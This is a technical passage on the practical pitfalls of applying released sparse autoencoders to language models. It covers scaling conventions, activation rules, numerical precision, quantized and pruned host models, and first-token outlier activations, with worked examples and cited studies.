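$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{raw}}/C, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} + W_{\text{enc}}\,(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}).$$

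The activation rule turns **z** into the latents' values, and the decoder's output is multiplied by C to return it to raw units:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol\theta}(\mathbf{z}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{raw}} = C\left(W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\right).$$

Multiplying **z** by C removes the division and collects all the constant terms into a new encoder bias:

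$$C\mathbf{z} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}_{\text{raw}} + \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

A value z is above its threshold θ exactly when Cz is above Cθ. If the thresholds also grow by a factor of C, the same latents pass, and each has C times its old value:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{C\boldsymbol\theta}(C\mathbf{z}) = C\;\text{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol\theta}(\mathbf{z}) = C\,\mathbf{f}.$$

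Since the latents' values now include the factor C, the decoder no longer has to multiply by it, except in the bias:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{raw}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,(C\mathbf{f}) + \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = C\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The two biases and the thresholds have absorbed the constant, and both weight matrices are unchanged.

For example, a one-dimensional SAE might have one latent, both weights equal to 1, C = 10, a decoder bias of 1, an encoder bias of −0.5 and a threshold of 2. For a raw activation of 50, the original version computes 50/10 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, which is above 2, and reconstructs 10 × (3.5 + 1) = 45. The folded version has an encoder bias of −15, a threshold of 20 and a decoder bias of 10. It computes 50 − 15 = 35, which is above 20, and reconstructs 35 + 10 = 45.

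The reconstructions agree, but the latent's value is 3.5 in the training version and 35 in the released one, which uses raw units and so gives values C times larger. The paper writes **f** for both, so the difference is easy to miss. Any cutoff or steering strength copied from one version to the other will be off by the same factor.

Another correct way to fold is to divide the encoder matrix by C and multiply the decoder matrix and decoder bias by C. This keeps the latents' values as they were in training but makes each decoder column C times longer. Two correctly folded copies of the same SAE can therefore produce different latent values for the same text.

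Llama Scope's post-processing does the same for the √d convention. Multiplying by √d/m, where m is the mean norm, is the same as dividing by C = m/√d, so the same replacements work for the thresholds and the decoder bias. Llama Scope's SAEs don't subtract the decoder bias before encoding, so the new encoder bias is C times the old one.

The configuration file for Llama Scope's layer 7 residual SAE with 131,072 latents contains a mean norm, 5.906, and the normalization setting `dataset-wise`. Anyone who loads the weights without the project's own code should check whether this constant has already been folded into them. The file also gives a JumpReLU threshold of 0.169. If that threshold is in normalized units, the equivalent for raw activations is about 0.0156, and a user who folded the constant into the biases but not the threshold would apply a threshold nearly eleven times too high.

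Transcoders can need two scaling constants, because their inputs and outputs are different vectors. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this by dividing both by the root mean square norm of the inputs. With separate constants C_in and C_out, anyone using latents in raw units would have to multiply the decoder matrix by C_out/C_in.

### Skipping a normalization or applying it twice

An SAE whose weights don't include the scaling constant C needs **x**_raw/C, so passing in **x**_raw makes the input C times too large. If C has been folded into the weights, the SAE needs **x**_raw, and dividing by C makes the input C times too small.

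In the toy SAE above, passing 50 to the original version gives a latent value of 48.5 instead of 3.5. Dividing 50 by 10 before passing it to the folded version gives 5 − 15 = −10, so the latent is inactive and the output is just the decoder bias.

Skipping normalization can also make the input too small, because the divisor C can be below 1. For the Llama Scope SAE with mean norm 5.906, √d is 64, so training multiplied activations by 64/5.906, or about 10.8. Skipping this step makes the inputs too small by that factor, and repeating it makes them too large by as much. With Gemma Scope's convention at the same layer, C would be roughly 6, so skipping the step would make the inputs too large and repeating it would make them too small.

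SAEs in the same release can need different normalization. The card *olmo 3 7b think saes* describes SAEs for the language model Olmo 3 7B Think. At layer 15 it lists `topk_64_raw` and `topk_64_layernorm`. Both have 163,840 latents and K = 64, so swapping them raises no shape error. However, the raw version reconstructs raw activations, while the layernorm version needs SAELens to normalize every vector at run time.

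The version of the training code can also matter. According to its changelog, SAELens began folding the trainer's estimated scaling factor into the weights after training. An SAE trained with an earlier version may need the factor at run time, even if its training settings match those of a newer SAE. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may also need it, because folding happens at the end. A later update made SAELens save the factor with such checkpoints.

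In some libraries, the data loader scales the activations. saev, a library for training SAEs on vision models, groups the switches for mean and norm scaling with the data options, separate from the SAE's own settings. Someone who receives only the SAE's settings may therefore not learn which switches were on. The documentation also advises leaving both off because of a bug.

### What a wrong scale does to the latents

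In an example SAE with three latents, a correctly scaled activation has projections of 10, 4 and 1 onto the encoder directions. Each latent has a bias of −1 and a JumpReLU threshold of 2. The table shows the values that remain active under JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK with K = 2 when the whole activation is at the wrong scale.

| Input scale | Before the activation rule | JumpReLU, threshold 2 | ReLU | TopK, K = 2 |
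|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4, 1, −0.5 | 4 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Correct | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 3 | 9, 3 | 9, 3 |
| Four times | 39, 15, 3 | 39, 15, 3 | 39, 15, 3 | 39, 15 |

The projections grow or shrink with the input, but the bias and threshold stay where they are. If s is the scale error, p the projection at the correct scale and b the bias, a JumpReLU latent is active when

$$s\,p + b > \theta, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{\theta - b}{s}.$$

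In the example, a latent needs a projection above 3 at the correct scale, above 6 at half that scale and above 0.75 at four times it. A wrong scale therefore acts like a wrong threshold on every latent. Strongly active latents stay active under almost any moderate error, while those near their threshold switch on or off.

The latent values also change, and correcting for the scale doesn't fully restore them. At half scale, the first latent is 4, which doubles to 8 instead of 9. At four times the scale, dividing its value by four gives 9.75. The same division gives 3.75 instead of 3 for the second latent, an error of 25%. The relative error is larger for weak latents because the bias is a larger share of their value.

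A ReLU SAE behaves much like a JumpReLU SAE with all thresholds at zero. Its negative biases keep weak latents off, but they have less effect as the input's magnitude grows.

In a real SAE, scaling the inputs far too high can activate thousands of latents. At a high enough scale, biases and thresholds hardly matter, and a latent is active whenever the input's projection onto its encoder direction is positive. If the 16,384 directions of a small Gemma Scope SAE were random, about half of them would have a positive projection for a given 2,304-dimensional activation. If the encoder and decoder directions were also equal, the active latents would add up to about 16,384/(2 × 2,304) ≈ 3.6 times the input, plus noise. The squared error would be about ten times that of predicting zero. Trained directions aren't random, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows why activating more latents doesn't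 keep improving the reconstruction.

If the input is far too small, a JumpReLU SAE has almost no active latents and its output is close to the decoder bias. FVU can then be much higher than 1, because the bias is still at the training scale. For example, if the decoder bias equals the mean activation and the squared length of the mean equals the variance, then with inputs ten times too small and no latents active, FVU is (0.01 + 0.81)/0.01 = 82.

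### Why TopK hides the error

A TopK SAE keeps K values whatever the scale of its input, so L0 can't be used to detect a scaling mismatch. OpenAI's code also applies ReLU after TopK, which could in principle lower L0, but Gao and colleagues note that the K largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of K.

In a TopK SAE without biases, a wrong scale would be nearly harmless because it would affect only the latents' values. Multiplying the input by s would multiply these values by s and leave their order unchanged, so the SAE would select the same latents and FVU would stay the same.

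Rescaling the input can change the order of the latents if their biases differ. In the example above, all three latents have the same bias, so their order never changes. If the third latent had a bias of +1.5 instead of −1, the values would be 9, 3 and 2.5 at the correct scale, and TopK would keep the first two latents. At half scale, the values would be 4, 1 and 2, and TopK would keep the first and third. L0 would be 2 in both cases.

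OpenAI's TopK encoder has no separate bias, but it subtracts a learned vector **b**_pre from the input. With the input at scale s, it ranks the entries of

$$W_{\text{enc}}\left(s\,\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}\right) = s\,W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} - W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}.$$

When s is very small, the second term dominates. It is the same for every token, so the SAE returns nearly the same K latents whatever the text. When s is very large, subtracting **b**_pre makes almost no difference, and some of the K latents represent the average activation. A user who looks at the latents for one sentence may not notice either problem, because the SAE always returns K latents. Comparing the latents for two unrelated texts would reveal the first problem.

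### Using the wrong activation rule

Llama Scope trained its SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU. Such a conversion replaces the rule "keep the K largest values for each token" with a fixed threshold that keeps K values per token on average.

Suppose K is 2, and the latent values are 9, 3 and 0.5 for one token and 5, 4 and 3.5 for another. TopK keeps 9 and 3 for the first token and 5 and 4 for the second. A threshold of 3.2 keeps only 9 for the first token but keeps 5, 4 and 3.5 for the second. Average L0 is still 2, although the set of active latents has changed for both tokens.

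During training, BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, so a token can have more or fewer than K. Applying that rule at inference would make one prompt's latents depend on the other prompts in the batch. SAELens therefore saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, which can process any number of tokens.

Converting an SAE to JumpReLU makes it more sensitive to input scale because the threshold is fixed. It also makes L0 useful again as a check. If the converted SAE's average L0 is far from the K used in training, incorrect input scaling is one likely cause.

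The configuration can leave the user unsure which activation rule to apply. The Llama Scope file for layer 7 gives the activation function as `jumprelu` and includes a threshold, but it also retains `top_k: 50` from training. Neuronpedia's *4-llamascope-res-32k* page lists a layer 4 SAE from the same suite with "jumprelu" as the architecture and "relu" as the activation function. These entries are compatible because applying ReLU and then a positive threshold gives the same result as JumpReLU, but a program that reads only the activation function would omit the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the architecture field was the misleading one, so the user has to read both fields.

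Applying ReLU to a converted SAE does more damage than applying TopK with the original K. TopK restores the training rule, provided the ranking and scale are also right. ReLU keeps every positive value, including the many small ones that were left out of reconstructions during training. For the two tokens above, it would keep all six values. In an SAE with tens of thousands of latents, it could keep hundreds or thousands per token.

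### Decoder columns of different lengths

A latent's value measures its contribution to the reconstruction only if its decoder column has length 1. A latent with value 4 and a column of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 2, while one with value 3 and a column of length 1 contributes a vector of length 3. Ordinary TopK with K = 1 would keep the first latent, although the second contributes more.

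Llama Scope's TopK rule multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder column before ranking, so it can keep a latent with a smaller value but a longer column over one with a larger value. If the user loads the weights into code that ranks the plain values, the SAE still returns K latents, but some of them are the wrong ones.

Trainers can remove this complication by giving every decoder column length 1. For a latent whose column has length n, they divide the column by n and multiply the latent's encoder row, encoder bias and threshold by n. This makes the latent's value n times larger and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If each latent has its own threshold, forgetting to rescale the thresholds changes which latents are active. A single threshold for all latents, as in the Llama Scope configuration, requires values in common units, so trainers must either make the columns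 length 1 or multiply each value by its column length before comparing it with the threshold.

Lieberum and colleagues kept the decoder columns at length 1 by rescaling them after every training update. Folding C their way does not change the decoder matrix, so the columns should still have length 1 in the release. A user can check this with one line of code. In *Norms of decoder weights*, sjgerstner measured the decoder vectors of the sparsest Gemma Scope transcoder at each layer and found that their lengths differed from 1 by at most about 0.00000024, which is consistent with float32 rounding.

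Columns of other lengths aren't necessarily a mistake, because some releases leave them that way on purpose. But the user should then multiply each latent's value by its column length before ranking the latents on a token or comparing their strengths.

### When the host model's activations are larger

The scale can be off even when the user applies the normalization correctly, because a fine-tuned model may have activations with larger norms than the model the SAE was trained on. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi applied a Gemma Scope SAE for the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version. The SAE's published L0 was 68. Excluding the first token, which had 5,245 active latents, the remaining 82 tokens averaged about 105, and 76 of them had more than 68. ShayanShamsi counted only latents with values above 1, so the true L0 could be higher.

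Someone from Google replied that this was expected, because the chat models generally have a higher activation norm, which makes more latents active. That fits the threshold formula above, but we can't tell from one prompt how much of the increase comes from scale, because the published L0 is an average over many documents and this prompt may have had more active latents for other reasons.

Lieberum and colleagues tested rescaling as a fix. They generated replies with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and rescaled its activations to have the same expected norm as the base model's. They then passed the rescaled activations to the base-model SAEs and compared L0 and FVU with the results for the original activations.

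Rescaling lowered the L0 of individual SAEs, so the larger norms did account for some of the extra latents. But it made the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction very slightly worse, as measured by the best FVU available at a given L0 across SAEs of different sparsity. The researchers see this as consistent with earlier evidence that SAEs work surprisingly well at L0 values other than the one they were trained for.

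A likely explanation is that rescaling switched off many extra latents that were helping to reconstruct the chat model's activations. Bringing L0 back to its published value is therefore not evidence that the SAE is working better. The result also doesn't apply to a forgotten scaling constant, which can make the input wrong by a factor of ten or more and can be corrected exactly. For a chat model whose activations have moderately larger norms, a user who wants fewer active latents could choose a sparser SAE from the same suite and leave the activations as they are.

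## Numerical precision and compressed models

Even at the right hook point and scale, the user's activations can differ from those the SAE was trained on because they are rounded differently. Users often run the host model at lower numerical precision than the SAE's trainers did, which saves memory. Some load a compressed model, with weights stored in a few bits each or with many weights set to zero.

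### Range and resolution

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some bits hold an exponent, which sets the number's size, and others hold a fraction, which supplies its digits. More exponent bits allow a wider range of sizes, and more fraction bits leave smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. Bfloat16 and float16 both have 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and fraction.

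| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 2,048 and 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1/8,388,608 | 1/4,096 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1/128 | 16 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1/1,024 | 2 |

Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%, but it can erase small updates to a large number. If one dimension of the residual stream holds 2,048 and a layer adds 6, the sum of 2,054 rounds back to 2,048 in bfloat16. Float16 can store 2,054 exactly.

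Float16 has the opposite weakness, a small range. A value that grows past its limit of 65,504 becomes infinite, and the next normalization may divide infinity by infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"). *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports losing two runs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 1B this way and recommends bfloat16 or float32 for deep layers. Computing FVU in float16 can also overflow, because it involves squaring values, and 256 squared is 65,536.

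### Where rounding enters

Rounding starts with the host model's weights. Each layer then rounds its output and the updated residual stream, and later layers compute from the rounded values. Converting the SAE to bfloat16 adds more error, partly by rounding its thresholds. The encoder also sums thousands of products for each latent, and the hardware rounds the total to bfloat16 even if it adds them in float32. Keeping the SAE in float32 and converting the activations to float32 before encoding avoids this added error, but doesn't restore precision already lost in the host model.

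Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 20.01 and a value of 20.05 before the activation rule. The latent is active in float32. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 1/8 apart, so both the value and the threshold round to 20, and the latent switches off because its value is no longer above the threshold. A value of 100.3 rounds to 100.5, a change of 0.2%.

If rounding changes a latent's value from z to z + ε, the latent can switch between active and inactive only if z is within |ε| of the threshold. In a TopK SAE, the latents at risk are those whose values are close to the Kth largest. If several of them round to the same value, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which ones stay active.

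Rounding can switch latents near their thresholds on or off, but this has little effect on averages. Training pushes each threshold towards the point where activating the latent reduces the squared error by about λ, the penalty for one active latent, so switching a borderline latent hardly changes the training objective. Rounding also switches some latents on and others off, so the changes in L0 partly cancel. L0 and FVU can therefore stay almost constant while the set of active latents for a particular token changes.

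### Running SAEs in bfloat16

Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs in float32 and then tested them with both the SAE and the host model in bfloat16. They plotted delta loss against L0 for each precision and found a negligible difference between the curves. The lower precision is therefore useful for splicing several SAEs into a model at once, which takes a lot of memory.

However, the curves are averages over many tokens, so they don't show whether the same latents were active. An SAE could also activate more latents and reconstruct somewhat better while staying on the same curve. The evaluation excluded BOS, EOS and padding tokens, so it didn't cover the very large activations at BOS.

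In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) passed original and altered activations for the same tokens through a fixed TopK SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, then correlated each latent's two sets of values. The average correlation was 0.99997 when he rounded stored activations to float16, and 0.99819 when he ran the host model in bfloat16.

Most of the bfloat16 error probably built up inside the model. Rounding the activations to float16 changed them by 0.02% of their length. Bfloat16 values are spaced eight times as far apart, so rounding once to bfloat16 should change the activations by about 0.16%. But running the model in bfloat16 changed them by 0.98%.

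These correlations are reassuring for latents that activate reasonably often, but Yeung left out latents active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, about 60% of the dictionary. The correlation can also be high despite some flips, because strong activations contribute most to it.

Storing activations much more coarsely can ruin the results. Yeung also tried 4 bits per dimension, with one scale for the whole vector. With levels from −7 to 7, the vector (70, 3, −2, 1) has a scale of 10 and becomes (70, 0, 0, 0). Real activations also have a few dimensions with much larger values than the rest, and the average correlation fell to 0.84 on GPT-2 small and 0.16 at layer 16 of Pythia-1.4B. Standardizing each dimension before rounding raised the correlation to 0.98 on GPT-2 small without making the raw file larger.

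Zhengfu He and colleagues trained Llama Scope with all activations and computations in bfloat16, citing the Gemma Scope comparison in support. But that comparison tested bfloat16 only for running SAEs, not for training them. The interpretability company Goodfire tested training directly in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, using eleven combinations of precision to train SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Storing the SAE's weights in bfloat16 did not measurably worsen the results when the optimizer's running averages stayed in float32.

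Compared with full precision, storing those running averages in 8 bits made little difference to the SAEs' scores on the standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks, but it made their reconstruction error 23 times as high on Gemma's first-position tokens, which Goodfire had left out of training. This result is about training, so it doesn't imply that running a finished SAE in bfloat16 has the same problem. It does show that an SAE can have a low average error on ordinary tokens and still have a large error on rare, very long vectors.

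### Quantized host models

Quantization stores a model's weights as small integers, with a shared scale for each group of weights. The levels of a simple integer format are evenly spaced, whereas bfloat16 values are closer together near zero. An 8-bit format has 256 levels, and a 4-bit format has only 16.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M to between 8 and 4 bits and applied a fixed SAE to each model's activations. As in Yeung's test, he correlated each latent's values on the same tokens before and after rounding. He counted a latent as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, and included only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens.

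The table also gives the change in perplexity, the exponential of the next-token loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Bits per weight | Gemma 2 2B: latents surviving | Gemma 2 2B: perplexity | Pythia-70M: latents surviving | Pythia-70M: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
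| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's latents fell below the cutoff, although perplexity rose by only 4%. None had a correlation below 0.5, so most still responded to much the same text, but less reliably. At 4 bits, 55% had a correlation below 0.5.

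Weak latents were the least likely to survive rounding. When Duan sorted Gemma's latents by their highest value in the original model, 5% of the weakest quarter survived 6-bit rounding, compared with 92% of the strongest quarter. We'd expect this if rounding adds errors of similar size to strong and weak latents.

The share of latents that survive depends heavily on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% survive with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. Correlation also doesn't change when all of a latent's values are scaled equally, so a latent whose values all halved would count as unchanged.

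Another weakness of the Gemma results is that the unquantized model's perplexity was far too high for Gemma 2 2B on ordinary text, at 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with longer context. A missing BOS token is one possible cause. Whatever the cause, the model may have been in an unusual state before Duan rounded its weights, which makes the apparent improvement at 7 bits hard to interpret.

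The LessWrong post *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* reports more optimistic results. It applied two widely used quantization methods to Gemma 3 4B and 12B and measured the FVU of the SAEs released for those models. Going from bfloat16 to 4 bits raised FVU only from 0.0035 to 0.0038 for the 4B model and from 0.0042 to 0.0044 for the 12B model. Next-token loss rose by 2.0% and 2.7%, respectively.

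Quantization changed the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAEs' ordinary reconstruction error, so the SAEs were reconstructing noticeably different vectors about as well as they reconstructed the originals.

These results are consistent with Duan's because FVU compares a reconstruction with the quantized model's own activation, not the original model's. Suppose quantization changes an activation from (3, 0.4) to (3, 2). The toy ReLU SAE from the first section reconstructs both vectors with zero error, even though its second latent rises from 0.4 to 2. The LessWrong author didn't compare individual latents and calls that the next step.

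The quantization methods also differ. Duan simulated simple rounding with one scale for each output channel. The post's 4-bit method, NF4, gives each small block of weights its own scale and spaces its quantization levels to match how weights are typically distributed. Latents may therefore be better preserved in a typical 4-bit model that people download than in Duan's test, but neither study measured this.

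The effect of quantization inside the network may also vary between models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found no substantial change in confidence or calibration at 4 or 8 bits. Phi-2 had more pairs of correlated neurons at full precision than when quantized, but quantization made little difference to this number in Llama-2-7B.

### Pruned host models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes those with the smallest absolute values. Wanda, a method that also takes the inputs into account, scores each weight by

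$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where the second factor is the norm of the weight's input over a sample of tokens. For example, a weight of 0.1 with an input norm of 20 scores 2, and a weight of 0.5 with an input norm of 1 scores 0.5. Wanda would remove the second weight first and magnitude pruning the first.

Borobia and colleagues applied Google's released SAEs to the layer 12 residual stream of pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The percentages in the table are the shares of weights removed.

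| Host model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64.2 |
| | Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| | Magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |
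| | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that released SAEs remain usable on Wanda-pruned models with up to half the weights removed. For Gemma 3 1B, that conclusion rests on a pruned model that no longer works. Its perplexity is 34,020, so it predicts text about as well as guessing at random among 34,020 tokens, yet the SAE's FVU is only 0.024 and its L0 is almost normal. With 30% of the weights removed, Wanda gives a lower FVU than magnitude pruning but a much higher perplexity.

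An FVU near 0.01 may be misleading, because a few activations with very large norms can dominate it and hide poor reconstructions of ordinary tokens. The even lower values in the LessWrong post may be misleading for the same reason.

L0 isn't a consistent warning sign either. Magnitude pruning lowered it in both models, possibly because removing weights shrank the activations while the SAE's thresholds stayed fixed. Wanda raised L0 in Gemma 2 2B.

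The study has other limits. Borobia and colleagues used 256-token contexts, which they suggest may partly explain the high perplexity of the unpruned Gemma 2 2B. They also didn't retrain the models after pruning.

To find out which latents survive pruning, they trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models and looked for matching decoder directions. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 1B, they found a match for 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Part of this gap could come from training. They compared SAEs with the same random seed, so if both started from the same weights, rarely active latents may match only because training hardly changed them. But Duan, who kept one SAE fixed, also found that frequent latents were more vulnerable to both quantization and pruning, so training can't be the whole explanation.

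In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) asked whether a pruned model needs a new SAE. They used Wanda to prune half of the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On each pruned model, they compared the original SAE, a new SAE trained on the pruned model, and pruned versions of the original SAE.

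The original SAE did about as well as the new one. For the attention output at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the original scored 0.852 on how well splicing it in preserved the pruned model's predictions, where 1 is the best score. The new one scored 0.824, and the original with a quarter of its weights removed scored 0.821.

Gupte and colleagues evaluated every SAE on pruned models, so their results don't show that the original SAE works as well on the pruned model as on the original model. The two SAEs for Gemma were also trained on different data. Gupte and colleagues trained the new one on The Pile, which they believed was Gemma Scope's dataset, but Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope on text like Gemma 1's pretraining data. The new SAE's slightly lower score could therefore reflect its training data rather than any advantage of keeping the old SAE.

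## First tokens and other outlier activations

The first token of a prompt is a special case for almost every SAE. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, one of the residual stream's 768 dimensions reaches about 3,000 at that position, while values at later positions are typically about a hundred times smaller. Many people who train SAEs leave such vectors out of the training data. A user who runs a downloaded SAE on every position in a prompt therefore often gives it at least one vector unlike any it was trained on.

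### How the first token becomes an outlier

An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from that token and each earlier one. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads in trained models put most of the weight on one token with a very small value vector, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

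The sink is usually the first token, whether or not it is a BOS token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks even in small models and on random token sequences. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's residual stream vector is much longer than average, but its keys and values are much shorter. The token still receives a lot of attention because its key points in a direction close to that of the other tokens' queries. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, no sinks emerged.

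Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the long vector arises in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies a fixed linear map to it, the same one in every prompt. These maps turn its vector towards a particular direction, **s**. One or two early MLPs then amplify this direction quadratically in a few output dimensions:

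$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{u})^2,$$

where **u** is the MLP's normalized input and λ_k is very large. A token with 30 times the usual component along **s** gets an output 900 times as large.

In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in the second layer creates the outlier, and the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels it. The layers in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the outlier's dimensions, so it stays in the residual stream. A residual stream SAE for any of these layers therefore receives the outlier in every prompt, while an MLP SAE should receive it mainly at the layers that create or cancel it.

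In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun and colleagues found that over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced an outlier at the first position. Once the outlier has formed, the vectors of different outlier tokens point in almost the same direction, so an SAE's latents at this position carry little information about the text.

Periods and newlines can become outliers later in the text. Early attention heads give these tokens unusually high weight on themselves, so they go through nearly the same fixed maps as a first token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler trigger, in which the outlier appears once a single dimension of the early MLP's input is large enough, or small enough in some models.

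### Whether outliers cause sinks

Outliers and sinks usually occur at the same token, and papers from 2026 disagree about whether one causes the other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that the outlier causes the sink. It reports that sinks consistently appear in layers after the outlier. Its explanation is that the first token has nearly the same vector in every prompt, and so nearly the same key.

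*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that the outlier appears two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. This makes it unlikely that the sink causes the outlier, but doesn't prove that the outlier causes the sink. The paper also reports an experiment that held the three largest dimensions fixed throughout Llama 3 8B. It concludes that the sink depends on a few such dimensions in models with RMSNorm and rotary position embeddings, while LayerNorm models produce it elsewhere. The sample was only eight sequences.

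The outlier seems to have some influence in GPT-2 small, which uses LayerNorm. On one short prompt, slightly raising the outlier dimension after normalization increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of cases across the heads and positions of layers 4 to 11.

Sun and colleagues tested the link by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with a different design. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of attention heads that put a lot of weight on the first token.

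| Design | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each sublayer | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a function applied to each dimension separately | 61.0% | 153 |
| Each head's output scaled by a gate that depends on the current activation | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 |

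All five models predict text about equally well. Extra normalization makes the outliers much smaller but leaves the sinks in place, and training only on late positions does nearly the opposite. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers can each occur without the other.

These findings are compatible. In an ordinary pretrained model, the outlier may well help produce the sink, while a model that can't form large outliers learns to make a sink in some other way. An SAE user works with an already trained model, so a bad reconstruction of the outlier can still destroy the sink.

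Users also can't infer from a model's design whether to expect outliers. Gemma 2 has the extra normalization after each sublayer, but its BOS token still reaches activation values of about 3,000. These values build up gradually over many layers instead of appearing in one.

### How many tokens are outliers

The table gives 2024 counts of outlier tokens for three pairs of base and chat models, on 100,000 tokens of The Pile. The activations come from the residual stream at a middle layer and are scaled to an average norm of √d. A token is an outlier if the norm of its scaled activation is above the threshold.

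| Model | Threshold | Threshold ÷ average norm | Share of tokens | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 50 | 1.6 | 0.049% | All BOS |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 50 | 1.6 | 0.169% | 29% BOS, 71% in the first ten positions |
| Gemma 1 2B | 300 | 6.6 | 0.189% | All BOS |
| Gemma 1 2B chat | 300 | 6.6 | 0.189% | All BOS |
| Mistral 7B | 200 | 3.1 | 0.187% | 63% BOS, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
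| Mistral 7B Instruct | 200 | 3.1 | 0.219% | 53% BOS, 46% newlines |

Outliers make up well under 1% of tokens in every model. The base and chat versions of each model share a threshold, so they can be compared with each other. Thresholds differ too much between model families for comparisons across them.

Converting the shares back to counts gives about 49 BOS outliers in both Qwen models and a little under 120 in both Mistral models. The Qwen chat model has about 120 further outliers near the start of the text, and the number of newline outliers rises from about 49 in base Mistral to about 100 in the chat version. The texts had no chat formatting, so fine-tuning itself must have changed which tokens become outliers. A list of excluded positions that works for a base model may therefore be incomplete for its chat version.

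The share of outliers also depends on sequence length. If only the first token is an outlier, it makes up about 0.1% of a 1,024-token sequence but 1.6% of a 64-token one.

### Why trainers exclude these positions

Lieberum and colleagues discarded activations at BOS, EOS and padding tokens when they trained Gemma Scope. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues started every document with a BOS token but excluded the activations at BOS and EOS tokens from training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which uses Gemma 2 2B, describes starting each document with BOS and excluding the activations at BOS and padding positions.

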